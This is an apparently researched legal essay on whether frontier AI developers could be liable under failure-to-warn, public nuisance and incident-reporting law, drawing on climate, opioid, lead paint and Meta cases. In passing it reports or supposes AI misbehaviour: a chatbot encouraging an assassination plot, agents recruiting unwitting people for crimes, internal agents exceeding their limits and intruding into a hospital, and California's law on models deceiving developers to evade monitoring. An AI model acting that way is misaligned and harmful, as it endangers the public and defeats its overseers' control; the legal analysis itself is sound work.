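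Under section 19 of the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, by contrast, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. A security guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked is careless because a thief might walk in, so the thief's crime can hardly excuse the guard. Under section 34, the guard is liable for the kinds of harm that made it careless to leave the door unlocked.

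The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people, led to multiple lawsuits. In one, the Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued fertilizer makers for not making their products harder to turn into explosives. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1999, partly because the bombers' deliberate acts had broken the chain of causation.

Victims of the bombing sued the Port Authority. In a 1985 report, its own security office had described how someone could park a car bomb in the public garage and had recommended closing the garage to the public. The Port Authority kept it open, and the bombers did almost exactly what the report described. In 2005 a jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority and 32% to the bombers. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had immunity as a public body, a protection that a private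 AI company would not have.

Like fertilizer, a frontier model has many harmless uses, and a developer that knew only that criminals might misuse its model could probably rely on the fertilizer decision. A developer whose own tests had shown how an amateur could use the model to get a pathogen past DNA suppliers would be much more like the Port Authority. The developer would have reason to warn the suppliers because someone might place such an order, so the attacker's crime in placing one should not excuse the developer's silence. If the attacker used the model to plan a shooting instead, the failure to warn about pathogens would be irrelevant.

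The attacker's choice also matters less if the model influenced it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. A chatbot had called his plan "very wise", and the sentencing judge found that he acted partly because of its encouragement.

Krook also describes AI agents that hire people online to unknowingly carry out parts of a crime. Krook worries that nobody would then be criminally responsible, because the workers would lack criminal intent and the law does not recognize an AI agent as a person. That gap would matter less to tort victims, because a courier who thinks he is delivering an ordinary parcel has not made the kind of deliberate choice that excused the Kentucky railroad. In Scenario C there may be no human criminal, in which case the developer could not blame the harm on someone else's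 crime.

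## Do the climate lawsuits extend the duty to warn to harms shared by everyone?

For the past nine years, American states, cities and counties have been suing oil companies over the costs of climate change. Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court* compares the suits to those against tobacco companies in the 1990s. More than two dozen climate suits are pending, and none had reached trial by September, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). Some come close to claiming that a company should have warned everyone about a harm that everyone shares. No American court appears to have accepted a duty that broad, and Maryland's supreme court has rejected it.

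### What the companies allegedly did

Baltimore sued 26 oil and gas companies in July 2018. As Booth (2026) summarizes the complaint in *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. B.P. P.L.C*, the city alleges that the companies had known for nearly 50 years that their fuels were changing the climate, but hid what they knew and attacked the public evidence. The city claims that people burned more fuel as a result, which raised emissions and made floods and heat waves worse. It wants the companies to pay the city's share of the resulting costs, such as repairs to flooded infrastructure. It does not ask a court to restrict their business.

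The companies allegedly deceived customers, lawmakers and regulators. Customers saw BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" and Exxon's advertisements for algae biofuels while Exxon was spending 0.2% of its capital on low-carbon energy. Officials might have limited emissions sooner if the companies had been candid.

A failure-to-warn claim works much better for customers than for lawmakers, because sellers have long owed warnings to their customers. The First Amendment also protects most lobbying from tort suits, even when it is misleading. But if the allegations are true, misleading lawmakers probably did more damage, because a law can cut everyone's emissions, while an honest advertisement changes the habits of only a few drivers.

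### Which suits claim a failure to warn

Baltimore claims failure to warn under both negligence and strict liability, along with nuisance and trespass. Annapolis and Anne Arundel County, also in Maryland, brought the same claims in 2021. Honolulu brought them against Sunoco and other companies, and Hawaii's supreme court allowed that suit to continue in 2023. The court ruled on jurisdiction and preemption (whether federal law displaces state law), but did not decide whom the companies should have warned.

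The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought the best-known suit in 2018, against Suncor and ExxonMobil. It concerns similar conduct, but the claims are for nuisance, trespass, civil conspiracy and unjust enrichment, not failure to warn. Boulder could therefore win in the U.S. Supreme Court without establishing that anyone had a duty to warn.

One suit concerns a single death, that of 65-year-old Juliana Leon, who was found unconscious in her car during the extreme heat of June 2021 in the Pacific Northwest and soon died of overheating, according to DW. Her daughter sued several oil companies in Washington State for wrongful death, public nuisance and failure to warn. The Climate Litigation Database's *Leon v. Exxon Mobil Corp* reports that she also wants the companies to fund a public education campaign, which would amount to warning the public decades late.

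In July 2026 the trial judge refused to dismiss Leon's case but limited it to claims that the companies failed to warn consumers in Washington and marketed to them deceptively. The judge thought a suit about one person and one weather event differed from the cities' suits over continuing damage, but was "skeptical" that the daughter could prove causation. BP, Chevron, Phillips 66 and Shell left the case in September by agreement with the daughter. By then the defendants had already given notice that they would seek an appeal. ExxonMobil and a smaller company, TransMontaigne Partners, remain in the case.

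### Suncor v. Boulder at the U.S. Supreme Court

Colorado's supreme court let Boulder's suit continue in May 2025, by 5–2. The majority reasoned that Boulder was seeking "compensation for allegedly tortious conduct" and was not trying to regulate emissions, in words that the Center for Climate Integrity's *Boulder and Exxons Coming Supreme Court Clash Explained* quotes. (The center supports the suits.)

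The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to review the ruling. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court will consider whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of interstate and international emissions on the global climate, and whether it has jurisdiction to hear the case. Boulder argues that the Colorado decision is not a final judgment because it only allowed the suit to go on, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority*.

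Justice Alito had recused himself, so eight justices heard the argument on October 5. A 4–4 split would let Boulder's suit proceed in state court, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). The justices seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids such suits but also doubted that the suits could be sustained, according to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*. No decision appears to have come by early December 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond expects one before July 2027.

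### Maryland's refusal to recognize a duty to "the entire human race"

On March 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Maryland became the first state supreme court to uphold the complete dismissal of a climate nuisance suit against energy companies, according to Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026). The court held that federal law preempted the claims of Baltimore and the other two local governments, and added that the claims would have failed under Maryland law anyway. ArentFox Schiff's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of Municipal Climate Litigation Against Energy Companies* describes the state-law ruling as an independent ground, so the dismissal could stand even if Boulder wins.

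The local governments had alleged that the companies failed to warn "any consumers or any other party". Booth, writing for the majority, interpreted this as a duty to warn "the entire human race", which would stretch tort law "beyond any manageable bounds". Booth relied on earlier Maryland cases in which the victim had no connection to the defendant:

- In *Valentine v. On Target* (1999), thieves stole guns from a shop. The court held that the dealer owed no duty to the public to guard against the theft and later criminal use of its guns.
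- In *Doe v. Pharmacia & Upjohn* (2005), a laboratory worker caught HIV at work and passed it to his wife. His employer owed her no duty.
- In *Gourdine v. Crews* (2008), a woman taking a combination of insulin medications had a debilitating episode at the wheel and killed another motorist. The drug's manufacturer owed him no duty.

Four of the seven justices joined this part of the opinion. Chief Justice Fader thought preemption settled the case and would not have addressed the common law. Justice Watts disagreed about preemption but agreed that the claims failed under state law. Only Justice Killough would have let the negligent failure-to-warn claim continue, and only "insofar as those claims are localized". He accepted that nobody has a duty to warn every user in the world.

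The majority read the claim more broadly than it had to. Cornelius Williams, whose brother brought asbestos home on his clothes, could recover damages in California without showing that the pipe maker should have warned him personally. Baltimore could similarly argue that a warning to the companies' customers would have reduced its losses. But those customers live all over the world, and fuel burned in India harms Baltimore as much as fuel burned in Maryland. A duty to warn only Maryland's drivers, which is roughly what Killough proposed, would be easy to manage but would have prevented little of the flooding.

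### Is this a matter for federal law?

Preemption is the companies' main defense. Booth accepted it in four steps:

- For more than a century, the U.S. Supreme Court has treated pollution that crosses state lines as a subject for federal law.
- Federal judges used to make the rules themselves, but the Clean Air Act replaced those rules for greenhouse gases, as the Court held in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011).
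- State law does not come back once Congress has replaced the judges' rules, unless a statute allows it. The Clean Air Act lets a state apply its law only to sources of pollution inside its own borders.
- The Act does not cover emissions in other countries, and suits over those would interfere with foreign policy.

Killough replied that the majority had "decided the case Defendants described". The defendants in the earlier cases had released the pollution themselves, whereas Baltimore was suing companies over what they told people about a product, and states have always policed deceptive marketing. The 2011 decision had also left open whether the Clean Air Act blocks suits under state law. The federal government argued in 2024 that the Act did not bar claims like Honolulu's, then changed sides under President Trump. It now warns that every locality could sue "essentially anyone in the world"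 (Fortune, 2026).

Killough seems to have the better argument about warnings. Unlike a company under an emissions limit, one with only a duty to warn can sell as much fuel as it likes once it has told the truth. The companies' best answer is that the damages would still depend on emissions everywhere. Their lawyer told the justices in October that 90,000 municipalities could each ask a jury for catastrophic damages, and a company facing that many claims might well cut production.

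Tobacco law is a mixed precedent for the plaintiffs. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court let smokers sue cigarette companies for fraud even though Congress had regulated cigarette advertising. But it blocked claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, because Congress had expressly barred states from adding such requirements. The Clean Air Act has no similar provision about warnings on fuel. If Congress ever prescribed a standard warning for AI models, developers would probably want the law to bar states from requiring stronger ones.

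### Tracing harm through billions of sources

Carbon dioxide from a car in Baltimore mixes with carbon dioxide from everywhere else, so nobody can trace a flood to one company's fuel. Justice Gould, who joined the Maryland majority, thought this made tort law unsuitable for these cases. Tort liability depends on whether a defendant's act created a foreseeable risk to someone, and no single sale of gasoline does that, because the harm comes only from total emissions.

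Courts have divided responsibility among companies before. The plaintiffs in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) were women who developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, and they could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from several manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

Scientists can now estimate the harm caused by a single company's emissions. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated that emissions linked to Chevron caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat from 1991 to 2020. In Germany, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the power company RWE to pay about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, which was RWE's estimated share of industrial emissions. In May 2025 the court in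 Hamm held that a large emitter could be liable for a proportionate share of such costs, but it dismissed his claim because the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about 1%.

Callahan and Mankin estimated the harm from the companies' fuel, but for a failure-to-warn claim Baltimore has to show how much of that harm came from the companies' silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company's fuel accounts for 3% of all emissions and that honest warnings would have cut its sales by 5%. Its silence would then account for 0.15% of emissions, or $1.5 million of a city's $1 billion in damage. Even that figure assumes that its customers would not have bought fuel from a rival instead.

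The figure could be far higher if the companies' campaign delayed climate laws by a decade. Gould pointed out that to establish this, a jury would have to decide what Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have done without the campaign, and then how much lower global emissions would have been. Killough admitted that causation was a demanding test but wanted the local governments to be able to gather evidence first. That is fair at such an early stage, though it is hard to imagine a document that could show how a senator would have voted in 1997 without the campaign.

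### What drivers already knew

The companies can also argue that the public already knew about the danger. Climate change has been in the news for decades, and the U.S. Senate approved an international treaty on it in 1992. In January 2025 a New York trial judge dismissed New York City's suit against ExxonMobil, BP and Shell over misleading green advertising. The judge ruled that the city could not argue both that consumers cared about climate change and that the companies had fooled them by not disclosing fossil fuels' role in it.

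The plaintiffs answer that the companies helped create the public's doubts and should not benefit from them. They can also use the Texas court's distinction between knowing that smoking is unhealthy and knowing that it is addictive. A driver in 1995 may have heard that scientists were worried without knowing that the oil companies' own researchers agreed with them. In Leon's case, the judge treated whether the danger was known or obvious as a factual dispute to resolve later.

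This answer is stronger for earlier years than for recent ones, and it does not solve the problem of causation, because someone who learned the truth in 1995 still had to drive to work.

### Should judges leave the problem to legislatures?

Climate policy involves a trade-off between future damage and the cost of energy today. Gould argued that Congress assigned this trade-off to the EPA, which has scientists and economists and can change its rules as the evidence changes, whereas a jury hears one case and decides once.

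Boulder and Baltimore reply that they want compensation, which courts routinely award. At the October argument, Justice Kagan compared Boulder's suit to those against tobacco companies and opioid manufacturers and said she was "waiting to see the distinction". Justice Kavanaugh saw a distinction in a "wall of precedent" that treats this kind of pollution as a federal matter. The plaintiffs also accuse the companies of misleading the lawmakers to whom judges would defer.

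Judicial deference makes more sense when someone else is addressing the problem. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, concluding that the Clean Air Act had never allowed it to regulate them to address climate change. Killough complained that after the majority's ruling "nobody can address the problem in Maryland". Congress may act, but possibly against the plaintiffs. Republicans introduced bills in September to shield fossil fuel companies from these suits, according to Inside Climate News, which also published *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

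### How an AI disaster would differ

Someone suing an AI developer would have far fewer possible culprits to consider than a climate plaintiff, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the attacker in Scenario A made his biological weapon with help from a hosted model, the developer's logs may contain the model's exact answers. Gould's objection that no single sale endangers anyone would have little force, because one conversation could be enough. The plaintiff's advantage shrinks if the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, where the developer keeps no logs. It disappears for diffuse harms, such as a gradual rise in online fraud to which dozens of models each contribute a little.

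A sudden disaster is also easier to litigate than a slow one. The attack on the power grid in Scenario B would have a date, a place and a list of the dead, like the heat wave that killed Juliana Leon. The plaintiffs would have to show what one utility would have done with one warning, which is much simpler than reconstructing fifty years of energy policy. But slow harm leaves time to correct a mistake. An honest account of climate change twenty years late could still have prevented some of the damage, while a warning about an engineered virus might be useless after a few weeks' delay.

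AI plaintiffs are worse off in that the catastrophe has not happened. Baltimore can show a judge its repair bills. A city that sued a developer today over the risk of an epidemic would have no losses to recover, and Lliuya's case shows how hard it is to win on a risk alone. In that case, experts could at least study the lake and the slopes above it. (A suit to stop a danger before it causes harm would more naturally rely on public nuisance.)

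The oil cases depend on a gap between what companies knew and what they told the public. The 2023 statement on extinction risk would make it easy for a plaintiff to prove that the AI companies whose heads signed it knew of the general danger, but hard to prove that they hid it. A narrower claim would have better prospects, because a company can talk freely about extinction and still keep quiet about a particular test result, as OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' posts on a German wiki. If a company advertised a safeguard that its own staff had found easy to get around, that would resemble Exxon's algae advertisements.

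Preemption should be a smaller obstacle for AI, unless Congress passes a law preempting state claims, because federal courts don't have a century of decisions on harm from AI models. Similarly, Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, argued to the justices that nobody has ever thought only federal law can provide a remedy when somebody in California releases a computer virus or a biological virus that causes mass damage in Colorado. He was defending a climate suit, but his examples are very close to Scenarios A and B.

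The Maryland court's view of duty would be harder for victims in Scenario A to overcome. They could argue that the developer should have warned a few dozen DNA suppliers, not the entire human race. But in *Gourdine*, the manufacturer owed no duty to the man the driver killed because he could have been anyone on the road, even though a warning to the driver or her doctor might have prevented the crash. The victims would have a better chance in California, where Cornelius Williams won.

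## Does public nuisance law fit society-wide hazards better?

The claim in *Gourdine* failed because the victim could have been anyone on the road, but a danger that broad helps the plaintiff in a public nuisance suit. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the right to travel on a highway or breathe reasonably clean air. The plaintiff is usually a public official, and the usual remedy is an order to abate the nuisance by removing the harmful condition or paying for its removal. Boulder's climate suit rests partly on this theory.

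### A right that belongs to everyone

The Restatement (Second) of Torts illustrates a public right with a polluted stream. If the pollution only stops a hundred landowners from using the water on their land, it interferes with private rights, but it interferes with a right held by the whole community once it closes a public beach or kills fish that anyone may catch. The Restatement also counts threats to public health and safety, such as a pond that breeds malarial mosquitoes or explosives stored in the middle of a city.

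An attorney general who sues on the public's behalf doesn't have to match each victim to a particular company's product or prove that a particular person would have heeded a warning, two problems that often defeat failure-to-warn claims. She must show that the company's conduct was a substantial cause of the condition as a whole, which she can do with statistics. But abatement doesn't compensate victims, and an individual can recover damages for a public nuisance only if her harm differs in kind from everyone else's.

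### Lead paint in California

In 2000, Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers, and other California cities and counties joined the case. Children had been swallowing flakes and dust from old walls, but after decades of repainting, it was rarely possible to tell which company had made the paint on a given wall.

In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable, relying on evidence that they, or in ConAgra's case a predecessor, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it would endanger children. The companies argued that each should answer only for its own contribution, but the court said a company is liable if its wrongful promotion was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance, even if others helped.

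The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard. The appeals court limited the fund to houses built before 1951 because it found too little evidence of such promotion after that. The trial court then cut the figure to about $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

*ConAgra* offers only limited support for a duty to warn, because in an earlier ruling in the same litigation the court described promoting a use known to be hazardous as far worse than failing to warn of a defect. A frontier developer would resemble the paint companies if it advertised a virology assistant to amateurs knowing that it could help them make a weapon, but not if it merely failed to disclose a worrying test result.

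### The opioid cases

Thousands of state and local governments sued drug companies over the opioid epidemic, mostly relying on public nuisance law. Newsday reports that most of the suits ended in settlements, which could total more than $50 billion. It also reports no decisive trend among the cases that went to trial.

Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in a public nuisance suit over opioids in 2019, but the state's supreme court reversed the award in 2021. The court said that Oklahoma courts had for a century limited public nuisance to crimes, physical damage to property, and offensive activity affecting property. The state's main complaint was that the company had marketed its drugs without warning of addiction, which the court considered an ordinary product liability claim. The court also objected that the company had no control over its pills after selling them and could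 remain liable indefinitely.

Two Ohio counties won about $650 million from pharmacy chains, but in 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products. The ruling depends on the statute's wording, so it has little bearing on states without a similar law.

The suit by Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County against the country's three largest drug distributors has gone the other way so far. By 2017, more than a tenth of the area's nearly 150,000 people were or had been addicted to opioids. A federal trial judge, David Faber, ruled for the companies in 2022, but a unanimous appeals court threw out that judgment in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025). West Virginia's supreme court had declined to say whether the distribution of opioids could support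 a nuisance claim, and the appeals court predicted that it would allow one.

Much of the evidence concerned warnings the distributors should have given the government. Federal law required them to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Over about four years, one distributor recorded 775 orders from a single pharmacy that exceeded the distributor's own limit, and reported 16 of them. Distributors also often raised a pharmacy's limit when its orders came close to it. Faber had treated overprescribing doctors and the illegal resale of pills as breaking the chain of causation, but Keenan told the trial court to reconsider this in light of what the distributors should have reported.

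She did not find the distributors liable. On remand, the distributors argued that Faber's factual findings still stood (Mealey's, *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (2026)). In March 2026, each side accused the other of misreading the appeals court's opinion (Mealey's, *Parties Say Other Side In Public Nuisance Opioid Case Gets 4th Circuit* (2026)).

### New Mexico v. Meta

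New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of harming the state's children through Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court then tried the public nuisance claim separately, without a jury. He ruled for the state on August 6 in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

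Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. He found that the harm had spread to public schools, hospitals and the police. For example, officers needed a warrant to open about three-quarters of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation because nobody at the company had reviewed them.

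The state's evidence was largely statistical. One expert estimated that a tenth of New Mexico's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. That estimate covered every platform, not just Meta's, and relied partly on survey data, which can't easily rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online. Meta's experts disputed the causal link. The judge found the state's evidence stronger as a whole and, following *ConAgra*, held Meta liable even though other companies had contributed to the harm.

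Biedscheid found that Meta's inadequate disclosure of its platforms' risks was a significant cause of the nuisance, because it kept parents and teachers from protecting children. He therefore ordered warnings as part of the abatement. Meta must show adults a banner linking to safety information every month, and show it to minors every week. It must also show new users under 18 a safety screen every day for their first 30 days. Biedscheid did not require proof that any particular parent would have acted differently.

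Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to Salvatore's *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (2026). He shortened the proposed program from 15 years to five and reduced the payments to reflect other companies' share of the harm. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls the theory of liability the first of its kind. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, so the ruling is one trial judge's view for now.

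### Would every risky product become a nuisance?

In the Huntington case, Faber worried that governments would bring nuisance suits over any product with a known risk, however useful. The commentary to section 8 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm (2020) raises a similar objection, calling public nuisance an "inapt vehicle" for harms caused by products. A nuisance claim can bypass the rules on defects and warnings that courts have spent decades refining. The commentary recommends that legislatures fill any gaps in product liability law.

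Alexander (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, cites section 8 against the Huntington ruling and argues that federal judges should not extend state law without guidance from the state's highest court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which campaigns for free enterprise, also criticizes using nuisance law for mass torts and says courts have mostly been skeptical of it.

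Keenan answered that product liability compensates individuals, while public nuisance protects a community, including people who never used the product. Section 8 also applies less directly to officials' claims than it seems to, because its rule concerns claimants seeking compensation for their own economic losses.

The best safeguard against unlimited liability is the requirement that the interference be unreasonable. A plaintiff can meet it by showing that the company broke a statute, as the distributors allegedly did, or that the harm outweighs the conduct's usefulness. A court that took this requirement seriously would have trouble ruling against a frontier developer that had tested its model carefully and told the right people what it found. But "unreasonable" is vague, and New Mexico's statute covers "anything affecting any number of citizens", so a company there has less guidance than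 the distributors had.

### Control after the sale

In 2008 Rhode Island's supreme court overturned a verdict against lead paint makers, partly because they no longer controlled the paint when it was poisoning children. Oklahoma's supreme court made the same point about opioid pills. If a company no longer controls the product causing the harm, ordering it to stop the harm seems pointless.

In *ConAgra*, the California court reasoned that a company that helped create a hazard can still pay someone else to remove it. And the distributors in *Huntington* chose whether to send each shipment.

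The objection hardly applies to a frontier developer that hosts its own model, because the developer, like Meta with Instagram, can still change the product while the harm is happening. A developer that uses a model only inside the company, as in Scenario C, is even more like the factory. A developer that has published its model's weights is in the paint makers' position, since the copies are on other people's computers. That would probably defeat the claim in Oklahoma or Rhode Island, but in California the developer might have to pay for defenses against what those copies can do.

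### Can one judge regulate an industry?

An order in a nuisance case binds only the defendant, so other companies can carry on as before. Biedscheid considered this a serious problem. He agreed that infinite scroll and autoplay contributed to compulsive use, but refused to restrict them. Restricting Meta alone could have damaged its business unreasonably, and might have conflicted with the First Amendment and Section 230 because those features affect how content appears. He also rejected the strictest age checks, predicting that they would shift users to other platforms. He left both problems to legislators and regulators. He refused to order a redesign of Meta's recommendation algorithm or appoint a monitor because the state's proposals were too vague to measure compliance.

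The judge's caution shows that judges can limit their own power in nuisance cases, though another judge might not. Legislatures can also take that power back, as Ohio's did. A nuisance suit is therefore most defensible when no legislature has acted and a judge can order a specific remedy.

A judge who restricted one frontier model would face the same difficulty. If three public models give equally useful help with pathogens, weakening one would lead the attacker in Scenario A to use another. The judge could still order the developer to share its test results with DNA suppliers, because those results would help suppliers catch orders placed with any model's help.

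### Florida's claim against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general included a public nuisance claim in a suit filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The suit's ten counts also include negligence and strict liability (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The attorney general wants the court to "abate what has become a dangerous public nuisance". OpenAI points to its protections for minors, such as age prediction and parental controls (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). No court appears to have ruled on the nuisance claim as of early December 2026.

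The allegation that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks seems designed to fit the *ConAgra* pattern of knowing promotion. Florida will have more trouble showing interference with a public right. The complaint relies partly on the deaths of individuals, including Adam Raine, who lived in California. A court could regard these deaths as separate private losses, like those of the landowners along the stream, unless Florida shows a wider burden on its schools, hospitals or police.

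New Mexico's judgment already restricts the chatbots of one AI developer, Meta, which trains its own models. Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualized conversations between its chatbots and users under 18 in the state. Meta had argued that people weren't using the chatbots as it intended, but he considered it entirely foreseeable that teenagers would misuse them.

### Which public right would a catastrophe violate?

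The epidemic in Scenario A would easily qualify as a public nuisance. Courts treated the spread of disease as one long before anyone sued over products, and a virus endangers everyone in a community. The blackout in Scenario B also qualifies if it stops hospitals and water pumps, even though customers buy electricity privately. An intrusion into one hospital, as in Scenario C, looks more like a wrong to that hospital and its patients, who can sue for negligence. It would come closer to a public nuisance if the model kept breaking into essential services across a region.

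### Can a court act before the catastrophe?

A court can order a company to abate a nuisance before anyone is hurt. Under the rule that New Mexico's First Judicial District Court applied, however, the harm must be "highly probable". If the harm is only uncertain or contingent, the plaintiff may have to wait and sue for damages afterwards. A one-in-100,000 chance each year that a developer's model will cause an epidemic is far below that threshold, and an injunction issued after an epidemic would be too late to prevent it.

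Some courts have been more flexible. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the ground could sink and that the chemicals could leak or explode, but no such disaster had happened. The state's environmental agency had licensed the site. In a separate opinion, Justice Ryan suggested that a court should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe.

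Ryan's rule suits catastrophic risk much better than New Mexico's does, but it shares a weakness with Learned Hand's test: a large enough imagined disaster can justify an order even if it is very unlikely. A court could guard against this by also considering the burden the order would impose. It should require strong evidence of danger before shutting down a model that hundreds of millions of people use, but much less before ordering the developer to brief a few dozen DNA suppliers.

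An attorney general could also argue that the hazard already exists, as with the explosives in the city, where nobody would have to prove that an explosion was likely this year. But people know roughly how gunpowder behaves, while experts disagree widely about what a frontier model could help an amateur do. The argument is more promising for internal agents like the one in Scenario C, because several have already acted outside their limits. A prosecutor who could show repeated intrusions could more plausibly argue that another was highly probable.

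In all these cases, the official has to know about the danger first. If the only evidence is in a developer's unpublished test results, nobody outside the company can ask a judge to act on it.

### What would abatement mean for a model?

For a hosted model, a court could order the developer to strengthen a safeguard, disable a capability or warn particular organizations. State borders would limit the effect. Biedscheid's safeguards protect only children in New Mexico. That makes sense for Instagram, but blocking a dangerous capability only for users in New Mexico would not protect the state from a virus made in Nevada with the model's help. If an order covered users everywhere, the developer could object, as the oil companies do against Boulder, that one state is making rules for the whole country.

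For published weights, abatement would mostly mean paying into a fund, which could cover better screening of DNA orders or monitoring sewage for new viruses, much as the lead paint fund paid to make homes safer. Courts disagree about whether this counts as abatement. Faber thought West Virginia law allowed only orders aimed at the distributors' own conduct, and rejected a $2.5 billion plan for treatment and prevention. Keenan held that abatement could include paying to repair the harm.

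Even a sympathetic court might not make a developer pay for everything. Under *ConAgra*, a government suing on the public's behalf can't recover what it has already spent fixing the nuisance, so a city that paid for its own emergency hospitals during an epidemic would need another claim to get that money back. Biedscheid refused to make Meta pay for new clinics or for harms that don't yet exist. Under his approach, a developer might have to pay for treatment after an epidemic but not for fifteen years of preparation for a possible one.

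## Would reporting to a regulator work better than warning the public?

Reporting laws require companies to tell a government agency about serious risks, usually in confidence. The agency might then act on behalf of people who could do nothing with a warning.

### Two older reporting laws

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products in the United States. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. The company must report "immediately", which the commission's rules define as within 24 hours, but a company that isn't sure whether it must report can usually take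 up to ten working days to investigate.

In 2012 Simon Chu and Charley Loh, executives of an American company that sold dehumidifiers made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree, learned that the machines were catching fire. Their company kept selling them and did not report the problem for about six months. Investigators linked the dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires. Three Gree companies agreed in 2021 to pay $91 million to resolve criminal charges. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted Chu and Loh, the first executives convicted of failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act. A judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison in 2025.

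Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has a similar trigger. Anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. A worrying result in laboratory animals can be enough to trigger this duty. The EPA generally allows 30 days to report, or 24 hours for an emergency such as a spill.

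A reporting law depends on companies to come forward. DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA alleged that the company kept this from the agency for about twenty years. The evidence reached the EPA through a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of people who lived near one of its plants. In 2005 the company agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

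### The AI reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone steals, changes or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
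- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

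New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report them. The 72 hours can start before a developer reaches a firm conclusion, as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition of an incident.

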